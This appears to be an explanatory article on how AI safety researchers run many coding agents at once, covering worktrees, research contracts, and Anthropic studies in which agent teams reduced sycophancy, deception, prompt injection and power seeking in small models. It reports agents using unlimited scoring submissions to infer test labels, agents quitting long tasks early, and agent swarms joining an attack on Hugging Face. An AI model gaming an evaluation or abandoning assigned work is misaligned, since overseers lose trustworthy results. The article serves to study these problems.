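# How one AI safety researcher runs many AI agents at once

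## What running many agents at once means in safety research

AI safety researchers study how AI systems might cause harm and how to prevent it. Much of the work is experimental. A researcher trains or questions a language model, counts how often it lies, flatters or helps with something dangerous, and looks for a way to make this happen less often. Since 2025, some researchers have given parts of their experiments to several agents at once. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by running commands, editing files and reading the results. The agents write code, train small models and analyse data, while one person sets the questions and judges the answers. Concurrency is the number of agents working for that person at once.

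Safety researchers want to run many agents at once because they have more questions than people to work on them. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* estimates that about 100 full-time researchers were thinking seriously about catastrophic AI risk in 2018, when OpenAI introduced GPT-1, and six times that many by 2025, still a small fraction of AI research as a whole. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, argues that each hour a researcher spends on a well-specified problem takes an hour away from the vaguer, riskier ideas that most need human judgement. Agents could free up that time by taking over the well-specified problems, but only if instructing them and checking their work takes less time than they save.

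### What an agent does in a session

A session is one continuous run of one agent, with its own instructions and memory. It begins with a prompt, the person's written request. Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, describes a loop in which the agent gathers context, acts, and verifies the result, with the three phases blending into one another. To fix failing tests, for example, the agent might run the tests, read the errors, find and read the relevant files, edit the code and run the tests again. The model uses the output of each step to choose the next, and a session can chain dozens of steps. The model only produces text, and a surrounding program, the harness, turns that text into commands on a computer. The person can stop the agent at any point, or type a correction that it reads before its next step.

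A session's memory is its context window, the text the model can take in at once. It holds the instructions, the conversation, the files the agent has opened and the output of its commands. When the window fills up, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, which can omit detailed instructions from early on. A new session starts without the earlier conversation, so an agent in a second terminal doesn't have the first agent's findings unless a person or a file provides them. Claude Code users keep standing instructions in a file that every session loads at the start.

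An agent can also start another agent, called a subagent, to do part of its task. Anthropic recommends subagents for side tasks that would fill the main session with search results or logs, because a subagent works in its own context window and returns only a summary. A researcher with three sessions open may therefore have a dozen agents running but receive reports from only three. Returning only a summary saves space in the main session's context window, but any details the summary omits never reach that session.

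### Repositories, worktrees and pull requests

Several agents writing code for the same study need to avoid overwriting one another's work. Researchers use ordinary software engineering tools for this. GitHub's *Repositories documentation* defines a repository as containing a project's code, its files and each file's revision history. A commit records a set of changes in that history. A branch is a separate line of commits that can later rejoin the main one.

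A repository normally has one working folder, which shows one branch at a time. Two agents in that folder would edit the same files, and one could start a training run while the other was halfway through changing the training script. Giving each agent its own worktree prevents this. A worktree is a separate working copy of the repository, in its own folder and usually on its own branch. According to the manual for Git, the program that keeps the history, a linked worktree shares everything with the repository except a few files of its own, such as the record of which branch it is on. The agents have a common history but edit separate working files. They still share the computer, so they can compete for the same graphics processors or overwrite each other's files in a shared results folder.

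When one of several agents finishes, its branch usually joins the study's shared code through a pull request, a packaged set of changes that the agent submits for review. GitHub's *About pull requests* lists the stages: create a branch, commit changes to it, open the request, review and discuss it, and merge it. The reviewer sees which lines changed, and automatic tests can run on the changes. If two branches change the same lines in different ways, Git cannot combine them by itself, which is called a merge conflict.

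### An example: six agents and a sycophantic model

A researcher might want to make a small open model less sycophantic. A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear, for example by giving in when a user states a wrong belief. The model is open, so anyone can download and retrain it. The researcher has six agents, and each tests a different remedy. One trains the model on invented conversations in which the user is wrong. Another trains it on pairs of answers, one honest and one flattering, so that it learns to prefer the honest one. A third adjusts the model's internal activations while it answers, without changing its training.

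The six-agent project is invented, but it closely resembles a real study and borrows that study's model and tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents reduce sycophancy in Qwen3.5-2B, a model with about two billion parameters. Each training run took roughly 30 minutes on one graphics processor, so trying many methods takes little compute.

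An empirical study of this kind passes through six stages, and only some of the work can run side by side.

| Stage | In the sycophancy project | Side by side? |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The researcher decides what counts as sycophancy, and picks the model and the tests | No, everything later depends on it |
| Literature | Agents read earlier work on causes, remedies and measurement | Yes, one topic per agent |
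| Code | Agents write one training script per remedy, and one scoring script for all | Remedies yes; the scoring script comes first |
| Runs | Each remedy changes its own copy of the model, and the scoring script tests it | Yes, as far as the processors allow |
| Analysis | Agents examine each remedy's results; someone compares all six | Single remedies yes, the comparison no |
| Write-up | Agents draft methods and figures; the researcher settles the conclusions | Drafts yes, conclusions no |

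Chen and colleagues used four agents for the literature stage, each with its own area, and had each read the shared survey before adding to it. All six remedies have to be scored with the same script, or their results are not comparable. In the study, the script covered two parts of SycophancyEval, a set of questions that encourage a model to agree with the user, and a part of ELEPHANT, which tests for flattery in personal advice. The study held out another benchmark, SYCON-Bench, in which the user pushes back over several turns. The agents never see a held-out test, so it shows whether a gain is real. The study also measured knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following to check that a remedy did not ruin the model for other purposes.

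To compare remedies, Chen and colleagues turn each benchmark result into the share of the possible improvement that a remedy achieves:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The baseline is the model's score before the remedy, and the optimum is 1. Suppose the original model sticks to the truth on 40% of the questions and the retrained one on 55%. The remedy has then closed a quarter of the gap, since (0.55 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.25.

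The stages that cannot run in parallel set a minimum length for the study. Suppose one researcher with one agent would need ten days, including three for the question, the comparison and the conclusions. Six agents could at best cut the other seven days to a little over one, so the study would take more than four days, and no number of agents would bring it below three. The work in those three days is also what researchers delegate least. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts its researchers' use of agents by phase of work, from deciding what to do to communicating results, and finds that high-level planning still makes up a minimal fraction of what the agents write.

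### Steering by hand, or leaving a team to it

The researcher can run the six agents in two ways. In the first, each agent has a separate session, and the researcher assigns the tasks, checks each session, corrects it and decides what it should do next. The agents don't need to exchange anything, because the researcher passes findings between them. Anthropic offers a screen for this way of working, which groups sessions by whether they need input, are still working or have finished. The software engineer Simon Willison works this way with simpler tools. In *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, Willison (2025) describes keeping several terminal windows open with a different agent in each, and making a fresh copy of the repository when two agents need the same code. When he is confident that no malicious instructions can reach an agent, he lets it act without asking permission so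 that it doesn't constantly interrupt him.

The other way is to have a team of agents work on their own to raise a score. The researcher writes a briefing, supplies the scoring program and sets a limit on time or money. The agents propose remedies, train, submit the results for scoring, read what the others have found and try again. Anthropic calls an agent that does this for alignment an automated alignment researcher, or AAR. In the study by Chen and colleagues, teams of five worked for up to 48 hours. An earlier software project shows how much such a team can do when the goal is easy to check. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini set 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. They produced 100,000 lines of code that could build the Linux kernel, without active human intervention and for $20,000 in model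 usage.

The two arrangements differ most in when the researcher has to pay attention. A researcher steering by hand has to pay attention throughout the study, while one running a team does most of the work before the start, designing a score worth raising, and after the end, checking whether the winning remedy works. Mixtures are common, since a session steered by a person can start its own subagents. Anthropic advises users to choose an arrangement based on who coordinates the work, whether the agents need to talk to one another, and whether they work on the same files.

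### Scored and open-ended tasks

A team also needs a measurable goal. A scored task is a research task whose success a program can measure as a number, such as a benchmark result. Wen and colleagues call these tasks "outcome-gradable". An open-ended task has no automatic measure, so a person must judge the outcome. Agents left alone with such a task have no signal showing which of their attempts was better. Steering by hand works for both kinds of task because the researcher supplies the missing judgement, but this takes their attention.

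Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute draw a similar distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Crisp tasks, such as writing a mathematical proof or the code for an experiment, have clear criteria that experts agree on. On fuzzy tasks, such as working out what a paper's results imply, reasonable experts can disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as telling whether a photograph contains a bus, but others cause trouble because people make systematic errors in judging them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research has many fuzzy tasks because nobody can safely measure what matters most, which is whether a powerful model would do harm once in use. Researchers have to measure proxies instead and judge how well these indicate whether the model would do harm.

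The sycophancy project contains both kinds of task. Improving the SycophancyEval result is a scored task. Deciding whether a model with a better result has become more honest, or has only learnt to contradict people, is open-ended. So is choosing the benchmarks, which determines what the project means by sycophancy. Bowkis and colleagues add that even work that looks crisp involves many small judgements, such as how to read a transcript. Agents make those judgements too, usually without anyone noticing.

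### Large swarms

With either way of running six agents, a researcher can still know what each one is working on. This differs from a swarm, in which hundreds or thousands of agents organise themselves. Understanding AI describes two cases from 2026. In July, hundreds of OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and formed teams and divided the work without being told to. In September, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had solved a famous mathematical problem together. OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, with tools for messaging them.

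Adding agents usually increases output less than proportionally. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, which Understanding AI also reports, found the largest gain between one agent and ten. Beyond that, more agents mostly reached the same result sooner. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, applies a measure from economics in which n workers together achieve n^λ times as much as one. A λ of 1 means that the workers don't hinder each other. Ord estimates a λ of 0.5 to 0.7 for swarms of one OpenAI model. If the same held for six agents on a safety study, they would do the work of about 2.5 to 3.5 agents.

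### From a forecast to a habit

Safety researchers were discussing the idea before the tools were ready. In January 2025 the essay *Building AI Research Fleets* forecast that research would go the way of manufacturing, where factories split the craft into specialised steps instead of replacing each craftsman with a machine. Fleets of agents would each master one step, and every researcher would become a middle manager who receives updates and requests for guidance. Thousands of agents might test slight variations of one approach and nearly all fail, which the essay counted as a strength. One reader objected in a comment that a fleet of specialised agents was only one possible design.

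What the essay said about management has held up better than what it said about specialisation. A screen that lists which sessions need input is close to what it described. But Wen and colleagues let each agent carry out the whole cycle from idea to analysis, and found in early trials that human-designed workflows often made the results worse.

Programmers' doubts were practical. Until the autumn of 2025, Willison saw little point in a second agent, because he had to review everything and could hardly keep up with one. In October he said he had changed his mind. He could still review only one significant change at a time, but he had found tasks that needed little review: trial versions he would throw away, questions about how existing code works, small repairs, and work he had specified in detail himself. This list only partly applies to safety research. The code for an experiment may be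 disposable, but someone has to check the result, because the researcher will publish it. *New trend*, an article in the software engineering newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, later reported that more software engineers were trying several agents at once.

The tools followed in 2026. In March, OpenAI made subagents generally available in Codex, its coding agent, in much the same form as in Claude Code (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's studies with teams of AARs appeared in April and August. By September, OpenAI reported that its researchers used coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once. The company counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so the statement doesn't show how many of them work on safety.

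## How the researcher divides and specifies the work

Before the six agents start on the sycophancy project, the researcher decides what each one should produce and writes it down, because agents can follow a badly worded instruction for hours before anyone checks their work. In *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, Mishra-Sharma (2026) advises scientists who leave agents working for days to spend most of their own time on the instructions.

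### Dividing the study

Some safety researchers divide their work into short write-ups of single results, much as programmers divide theirs into pull requests. Each write-up explains what the agent did, what it found, why the result is interesting and how to repeat it, clearly enough for someone who knows the field but not the experiment. The question "Does training on pairs of honest and flattering answers reduce sycophancy?" is about the right size for one write-up, while the goal "Reduce sycophancy" is too large because it would produce many results, some of which depend on others. A new agent can also read a small write-up instead of the whole conversation that led to it.

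Ethan Elasky, who uses Claude Code for AI safety research and for an iPhone app, has the main agent work out which tasks can run at the same time. Elasky's *A Scalable Workflow for Herding AI Agents Toward Your Goals* recommends that the main agent draw a dependency graph, a diagram of which tasks need results from others, and start subagents only on the independent ones. Elasky limits the number of subagents to about five at once because the reports from more would fill the main agent's context window.

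Several common kinds of research work split well:

- **Random seeds.** A seed fixes the chance elements of a training run. Repeating a run with different seeds shows how much of a result is luck.
- **Ablations.** Each agent removes one component of a method and compares the result with the full version.
- **Replications.** An agent rebuilds an earlier result from its description.
- **Literature searches.** Each agent takes one topic.

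The researcher can write all the instructions for independent tasks before any result arrives, but not when each step depends on the last. Suppose an agent wants to try eight training settings that each take half an hour. Eight processors can finish in half an hour if the agent picks all the settings in advance, but the work takes four hours if it picks each one after seeing the previous result, however many agents are available.

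Debugging often has to be done in sequence. Mishra-Sharma had Claude write a Boltzmann solver, a program that calculates how matter and radiation evolved in the early universe. A small error early in the calculation shifts everything after it, so someone has to trace a wrong answer back through the whole calculation. Mishra-Sharma contrasts this with Carlini's C compiler, which many agents could build in parallel, and thinks one agent working in sequence, with subagents where needed, may suit the solver better.

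Some researchers run experiments in sequence even when they could run them in parallel. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, had one agent improve the design of an image-recognition model through about a hundred experiments over ten weeks. The agent changed one thing at a time, and every successful change became part of the baseline for the next experiment. Running experiments in parallel would have saved time, but the researchers thought it would make the effect of each change harder to identify. The six sycophancy remedies avoid this problem because each starts from the same untrained model. But the six results don't show how two remedies would work together, so an experiment that combines the best two has to wait until those results are in.

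Elasky points out that running agents at once also helps little when they need the same graphics processor or the same rate-limited online service.

### A contract for one agent

Once the researcher has divided the study, each agent needs a specification for its piece. One form is a research contract, in which the researcher states the question and the conditions, and the agent returns results, code, logs and a report in a fixed format. The contract leaves room for the agent's own ideas, but the format stays the same. If each of the six agents reported in its own way, the researcher would have to work out where everything was before checking any of it.

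An invented contract for the agent that trains on pairs of answers might read as follows.

| Part | Instruction to the agent |
|---|---|
| Question | Does training Qwen3.5-2B on pairs of honest and flattering answers make it give in less often when a user states a wrong belief? Compare it with the untrained model. |
| Permitted files | Write only in this remedy's folder. Read the literature survey and the scoring script, but change neither. Do not train on benchmark questions or on text from a larger model. |
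| Compute limit | Use one graphics processor and at most twelve training runs of 30 minutes. Keep three of the twelve for the final check. |
| Stopping rule | Stop exploring after nine runs, or after four in a row without improvement. Stop at once and report if the untrained model's score differs from the recorded one by more than two points. |
| Required evidence | Write a prediction before the first run. Train the best setting with three random seeds and give every benchmark score, including knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following. List all runs, failed ones included. Attach twenty of the model's answers, picked at random, and one command that repeats the main result. |

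The answer to the question can be "no", so an agent whose remedy fails can still finish its task. The list of permitted files keeps the scoring script the same for all six agents. The ban on benchmark questions and text from larger models follows the rules Chen and colleagues gave their agents, so that any gain has to come from the method.

The compute limit matters more when several agents share graphics processors. Twelve half-hour runs for each of six agents take 36 processor-hours. A researcher with two processors would wait at least 18 hours for the results, so might prefer to start with three remedies.

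Agents need a stopping rule because they tend to stop at the wrong time. Mishra-Sharma describes agents that find an excuse to finish before a long task is complete, and recommends a "Ralph loop", which sends an agent back to work each time it claims to be done. *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (2026) reports that agents improving a search system for telecom support tickets often stalled or ran redundant experiments when told to "never stop". An external script worked better, keeping the agents going until the researcher ended it. A loop only helps if the agent still has something worth trying, so the invented contract also limits the number of runs.

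Writing a prediction first makes it harder to explain a result away afterwards. Chen and colleagues similarly required each agent to write a short paper before training that described its method without results. The system froze the text so that the agent couldn't revise it once the score arrived. Elasky uses predictions to test an agent's understanding of the code. A subagent predicts how long a run will take and what it will produce, then compares the prediction with what happens. Any difference goes into the project's specification.

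### Specifications that outlast a session

A contract covers one task, but Elasky also keeps a lasting specification for the whole project. The main agent delegates the detailed work to subagents. To write the specification for existing code, it sends subagents to read different parts, combines their descriptions, and sends others to check the code against the result. The agents repeat this until they find no more problems. A separate section lists known bugs so that agents don't mistake them for intended behaviour.

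Elasky also declares a scope for each task, meaning the standard the work should meet. A rough chart for a blog post needs less care than a figure for a scientific paper, and an agent that doesn't know which one it is making may put in the wrong amount of effort. He advises against naming a particular researcher as an example to follow, because agents then copy superficial features of that person's style.

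A lasting record should include failures so that later sessions don't repeat them. Mishra-Sharma had Claude keep a progress file with its current status, its measured accuracy, and which approaches hadn't worked and why. Claude could also edit its standing instructions as it learnt more about the problem. This is convenient, but after a few days the researcher may not know exactly what the instructions are unless they read the changes.

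### How Staff A prepares long runs

The best-documented example of this kind of preparation comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which examined 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. The one it calls Technical Staff A, who had the largest estimated time savings, puts much of his effort into detailed plans and instructions for checking the work. His agents can then sometimes run alone for one to three hours or more while he starts other sessions.

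He often has more than ten terminal sessions open, moves frequently between projects, and uses worktrees for separate changes to the same repository. He also uses a version of the Ralph loop that repeatedly gives an agent the same prompt file. Even so, on a typical active day he averaged only about 2.3 main agents working at once. The other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52.

The checking instructions matter as much as the plan, since an agent that can't tell whether a step worked has to ask or guess. The agent working on Mishra-Sharma's solver compared its output with CLASS, an established program for the same calculation, and aimed to match it to within 0.1%. Mishra-Sharma chose this figure because CLASS and the other standard program typically agree about that closely. But for a while the agent tested only one set of physical parameters, so it missed errors that appeared with other parameters.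 The instructions need to specify which cases to test as well as how closely the results should match.

Staff A sent only two messages in the session for which METR estimated his largest time saving. He asked the agent to evaluate 23 software tools against an evaluation specification. Other sessions with large savings began from plans he had already written. This is consistent with preparation saving time, but METR measured his activity in each session separately, so a session's estimate doesn't account for time he spent writing its plan elsewhere. The tasks also suited long unattended runs because he knew what a finished result would look like.

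### Known end points and open directions

*Human-Guided Agentic Research*, a proposed research agenda, calls this kind of work destination-focused. The researcher knows the end state they want and can check whether the agent has reached it. In direction-focused research, the researcher follows a lead without knowing where it goes. For example, if one of the six remedies improves the sycophancy score but the retrained model now contradicts users who are right, finding out why is direction-focused research.

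Whether a task has a known end point is separate from whether it is scored or open-ended, which concerns how to measure success. For example, a survey of the literature on sycophancy has a known end point, but no program can score how good it is.

An open direction is harder to put in a contract because it has no obvious stopping point and nothing signals when the work has gone off course. A promising route may make results worse before it makes them better. Errors also spread further. If an agent misreads an early experiment and then starts five lines of work from it, all five may be worthless. In a comment on the agenda, a researcher who studies the internal workings of models said such errors often arise when agents enlarge an experiment before they understand the small version, or turn single findings into general rules that later work relies on. Telling agents to report data without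 interpreting it reduced both problems in that researcher's projects.

When the direction is open, the researcher can specify the work up to the next decision. For the model that contradicts users, the researcher might write a contract for an agent to read 100 answers that do this, group them by type and report back before training anything. The researcher then chooses which group to investigate.

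Another approach is to fix the research direction and let the agent decide how to pursue it. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), an agent first submits a written proposal that sets out a direction, relates it to earlier work and explains why a serious human researcher would care about it. A supervisor then meets the agent regularly to check that it is still following the approved direction, but offers no new topics or detailed technical advice. The agent must formally request any change of direction.

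Another reader of the agenda objected to holding agents to a direction, because leaving the original goal for something more important can be the whole point of research. An agent can formally request such a change, but the supervisor then has to judge from the agent's description whether a surprise is important.

### Prescribing the goal and prescribing the steps

Researchers disagree about how much a specification should prescribe. The strongest evidence for prescribing less comes from the development logs of Wen and colleagues, whose agents looked for ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. They first gave the agents a fixed workflow: propose ideas, plan, write code, run a quick test, train in full, analyse and repeat. Agents with no workflow did better. When an idea depended on an untested assumption, agents on the fixed workflow went on to full training without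 testing it, while the others ran a small test of the assumption first. Wen and colleagues saw this in many development runs but didn't confirm it at full scale.

The logs also show that agents made much less progress when Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance. Many of the ideas sounded principled but didn't work, and agents that committed to them wasted compute they would otherwise have redirected. Vague directions worked better. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), for example, one agent's prompt suggested interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another's suggested giving some training examples more weight than others. In a full-scale comparison with nine agents per group, agents given different vague directions progressed faster and reached a better final score than agents given none.

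In a newer experiment, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from specific ideas by experienced human researchers and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both groups reached similar scores. Agents given a human idea were told to implement it faithfully first, but they could abandon it after a fair try if another method clearly did better. The harm in the earlier study may therefore have come more from committing agents to an idea than from the idea being specific. The two studies also differed in their tasks, their models and who wrote the ideas, so the cause remains uncertain.

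There is also evidence that agents need a good deal of direction. Researchers who have tried contracts find that careful specifications help, while agents tend to fail when simply asked to investigate a phenomenon. The telecom study found that agents without explicit guidance mostly adjusted standard training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. The study addressed this by defining which kinds of change the agents should explore.

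Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate goals from steps. Wen and colleagues let their agents choose a method, but gave them a precise goal, a scoring tool, datasets and working code for earlier methods. Chen and colleagues gave each agent a detailed briefing: the behaviour to fix, how the overall score works, the benchmarks with the model's current results, a warning that a hidden test would follow, and the hard rules. The briefing also included a one-line hint for each benchmark about what would improve the result, but it did not list the steps of an experiment. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing test tasks for agents, also advises describing the end result, leaving the method open, and being "as broad as possible and as specific as necessary".

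However, some successful specifications prescribe steps. Elasky prefers a plan with too much detail to one with too little, because recovering from a half-built mistake takes more work. *FARS* (2026) goes further. It describes a system that carries out whole studies without human help, in which a planning agent turns each proposal into a contract with ordered steps and executable instructions, because a study needs control over its details and a complete record. These plans differ from the workflow that failed for Wen and colleagues because an agent writes each one for a particular study after reading its proposal. Detailed steps make sense when someone already knows what has to happen, as with most software changes or a replication, but less sense when the task is to find the right experiment.

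Other steps are worth prescribing because they protect the evidence, such as the frozen paper in Chen and colleagues' study and the three random seeds in the invented contract. These rules control how an agent tests and records an idea, but the agent can still choose the idea.

A rule about testing can affect which ideas an agent tries. Safdar and Saadeldin told their agent to keep a change if it beat the best result so far and discard it otherwise. The agent then proposed mostly small, safe changes, since a bold change that took several steps to improve the result would be discarded after the first. A single early idea produced about 80% of the accuracy gain on one of the main benchmarks. When progress stalled, they asked for bolder ideas and listed five possible directions as examples. The agent tried versions of all five. This was one run with one agent, but it suggests that researchers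 should choose examples as carefully as instructions.

A precise goal also requires the researcher to know what they want. One reader of Elasky's post replied that they spent most of their day working out what the specification should be, and that Claude couldn't run for long without their feedback. A researcher who isn't yet sure what counts as sycophancy has the same problem. They could have one agent collect examples of the model giving in, and read those examples before writing the six contracts, though the other five agents have nothing useful to do until the contracts are written.

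## Teams of agents working to raise a score

Anthropic has published two studies of teams of agents that worked on their own to raise a score. In April 2026, nine agents worked together on one open research problem. In August, each team of five agents tried to fix one of ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

In the April study, Wen and colleagues had their agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a capable model when its only teacher is a less capable one. Safety researchers care about this because people may one day have to supervise models smarter than themselves. In the experiment, a small model stands in for the people.

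The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with about half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with about four billion. Their main task was to pick the better of two chatbot replies. The teacher labeled examples, often wrongly, and the student had to learn from those labels without seeing the correct ones. A student that only imitates its teacher also picks up the teacher's mistakes. A good training method gets the student to use what it has already learned and do better than the teacher.

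Wen and colleagues measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Each term is a score on held-out test questions. The ceiling is the same strong model's score after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher picks the better reply 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap, so its PGR is 0.5. A student with a PGR of 1 does as well as if it had been trained on correct labels, but it can still make mistakes.

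Before any agent started, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. One trains the student on all the teacher's labels, and another uses only the labels the teacher is confident about. A third relies on the student's own judgements before training, and the fourth trains the student to write critiques that help the teacher. The best of the four reached a PGR of 0.23.

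Wen and colleagues then started nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The agents shared a forum for their findings and a store for their code, but only a remote server held the correct labels. After training a student, an agent sent the student's answers to the server, which returned a PGR. Agents could submit answers without limit. Each training run took less than two hours, so an agent could try several ideas in a day. After five days and 800 agent-hours, the best PGR was 0.97.

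One of the agents' simpler methods, with a PGR of 0.68, first trains the student on the half of the examples where the teacher is most confident, then on all of them with smaller training steps. This way, the student learns the reliable patterns before it trains on the noisier labels.

A more elaborate method reached 0.78 by estimating which labels are wrong. The untrained student chooses between the two replies several times, with different wordings and in both orders, which shows how strongly and consistently it leans one way. The method uses this and the teacher's confidence to estimate how likely each label is to be wrong. It then combines the teacher's label with the student's leaning into a probability that each reply is the better one. The student trains on these probabilities, and the method repeats the calculation with the trained student.

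### Comparing the agents with the two researchers

The agents took five days and the researchers seven, but the agents worked far more hours in total. The two researchers would have worked 112 hours if they worked eight hours a day, and the agents worked 800, about seven times as many. An hour of an agent's work isn't equivalent to an hour of a researcher's, but the difference shows that the agents got their result by searching for much longer, not just by working faster.

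Wen and colleagues also gave the agents working code for the researchers' methods, so the agents' five days built on the seven that people had already spent. The two researchers tuned published methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The comparison would have been closer if the study had given people the same freedom and the same number of hours.

The best PGR, 0.97, may overestimate how well the method would do on new questions, because the agents could submit for scoring without limit. They learned from each score which ideas worked on those particular test questions, and they also used the scores to work out the correct labels for a few of them. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions in effect turned the test set into a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods rather than to judge the final one.

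### Trying the methods elsewhere

Wen and colleagues got better evidence by applying two of the agents' methods from the chat task to two tasks they had kept out of the search. One was judging whether answers to maths problems are correct, and the other was judging whether computer programs are correct. They adjusted the methods' settings for these tasks but didn't change the methods themselves.

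According to Anthropic, the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, and even the code score was twice the human baseline. The second-best method reached 0.75 on maths but made performance on code worse. It relied heavily on judgements the student made before training, and the student was much worse at judging code than maths. A method can therefore work well on one task and fail on a similar-looking one, depending on what the student already knows.

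Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems and data on which chat replies are more helpful. Their best attempt improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as a test of the most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say they tested the method that estimates wrong labels, which had a PGR of 0.78. The study includes no production test of the method that reached 0.97.

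The production test failed for a similar reason to the test on code. Sonnet 4's initial leanings between replies were too weak to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they measured these leanings too crudely, because they had the model choose A or B in a single token without reasoning first. The method could still work on a large model, but there is no evidence yet that it does.

### Ten alignment failures

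The August study, by Chen and colleagues, expanded from one research problem to ten alignment failures, including the sycophancy problem from the earlier example. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure until they stopped making progress or reached 48 hours. Every method had the same half-hour training limit.

Each agent repeated the same cycle. It read the literature survey and the other agents' results, chose a method and described it in writing. After a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained the target model and sent it to a separate evaluator. It posted the score for the other agents to see, then started the next attempt in a new session with a file recording what it had already tried. Because the evaluator received the trained model itself and returned only overall scores, these agents had less opportunity to work out the correct answers than those in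 the April study, who had submitted answers to test questions.

The overall score combined three to five benchmarks. The evaluator calculated the closed fraction for each one, meaning the share of the possible improvement, and then took the geometric mean. For n benchmarks this is

score = (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n)

where each c is a closed fraction. Suppose a method closes 0.8 of the gap on two benchmarks and 0.1 on a third. The ordinary average is about 0.57, but the geometric mean is only 0.4. If any benchmark stays at its starting level or gets worse, the whole score is zero. An agent therefore can't do well by raising one easy benchmark and ignoring the rest.

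The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
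| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that comes in disguise | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
| Social bias | Writes differently about people because of their demographic group | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
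| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |

The percentages don't rank the failures by difficulty, because the models and benchmarks differ. A low total can also include large improvements on some benchmarks. The best sycophancy method closed 68% of the gap on questions asking for feedback and 33% on personal advice. Its total was 26%, so it must have closed less than a tenth of the gap on the remaining benchmark.

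That method adjusted the model's internal activations to steer it away from flattery, then trained the original model to match the steered one. Chen and colleagues tested how much the choice of training method mattered by restricting it in separate runs. Agents that could only train on example answers, but could create any examples they liked, closed 4.5% of the gap. Agents that could also train the model to match a frozen copy of itself, for instance so that it gave the same answer with and without pressure from the user, closed 18.7%. These were single runs on one failure, but they suggest that the agents gained more from finding the right kind of training than from writing better examples.

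### Did the models really improve?

The evidence that the improvements were real is stronger than in the April study. Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents, and the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten. They also used the methods to train models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the improvements held. However, some hidden benchmarks were more similar to the visible ones than others were. The power-seeking test used new games from a collection the agents had already worked with, while the prompt-injection test took place in a different setting where the model uses tools.

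Chen and colleagues also tested the models with Petri, an open-source tool in which one model invents situations that might provoke bad behaviour and grades the responses from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every kind of failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. This is good evidence because the researchers didn't use Petri to choose between these methods.

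Using several benchmarks seems to have been important. When a team worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap there and did well on the hidden test. But on two related benchmarks it closed 2% and −12% of the gap, so the model got worse on the second. Three larger teams each improved their score on a different jailbreak benchmark, but their winning methods made almost no difference, on average, on benchmarks the teams hadn't seen.

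Even with several benchmarks, a higher score didn't always mean a safer model. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5 on Petri. A method from the middle of the rankings lowered this to 5.4 and the winning method lowered it to 5.7, a difference within the margin of error. For prompt injection, the middle method lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.5, and the winner lowered it to 2.1. Chen and colleagues checked only four methods on each of these failures, so they can't tell whether progress levelled off. But a researcher can't assume from a rising benchmark score that the model's behaviour is still improving at the same rate.

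All ten winning models also became worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The study rejected a method only if the model became clearly worse at knowledge questions, arithmetic or instruction-following. With 200 to 300 questions in each test, only a drop of more than roughly 11 to 13 points counted as clear. Anthropic's summary of the study describes the fixes as working "without degrading capabilities", but Chen and colleagues' revised report describes capability as "largely" preserved, which fits the figures better.

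### Thirty ideas from 28 researchers

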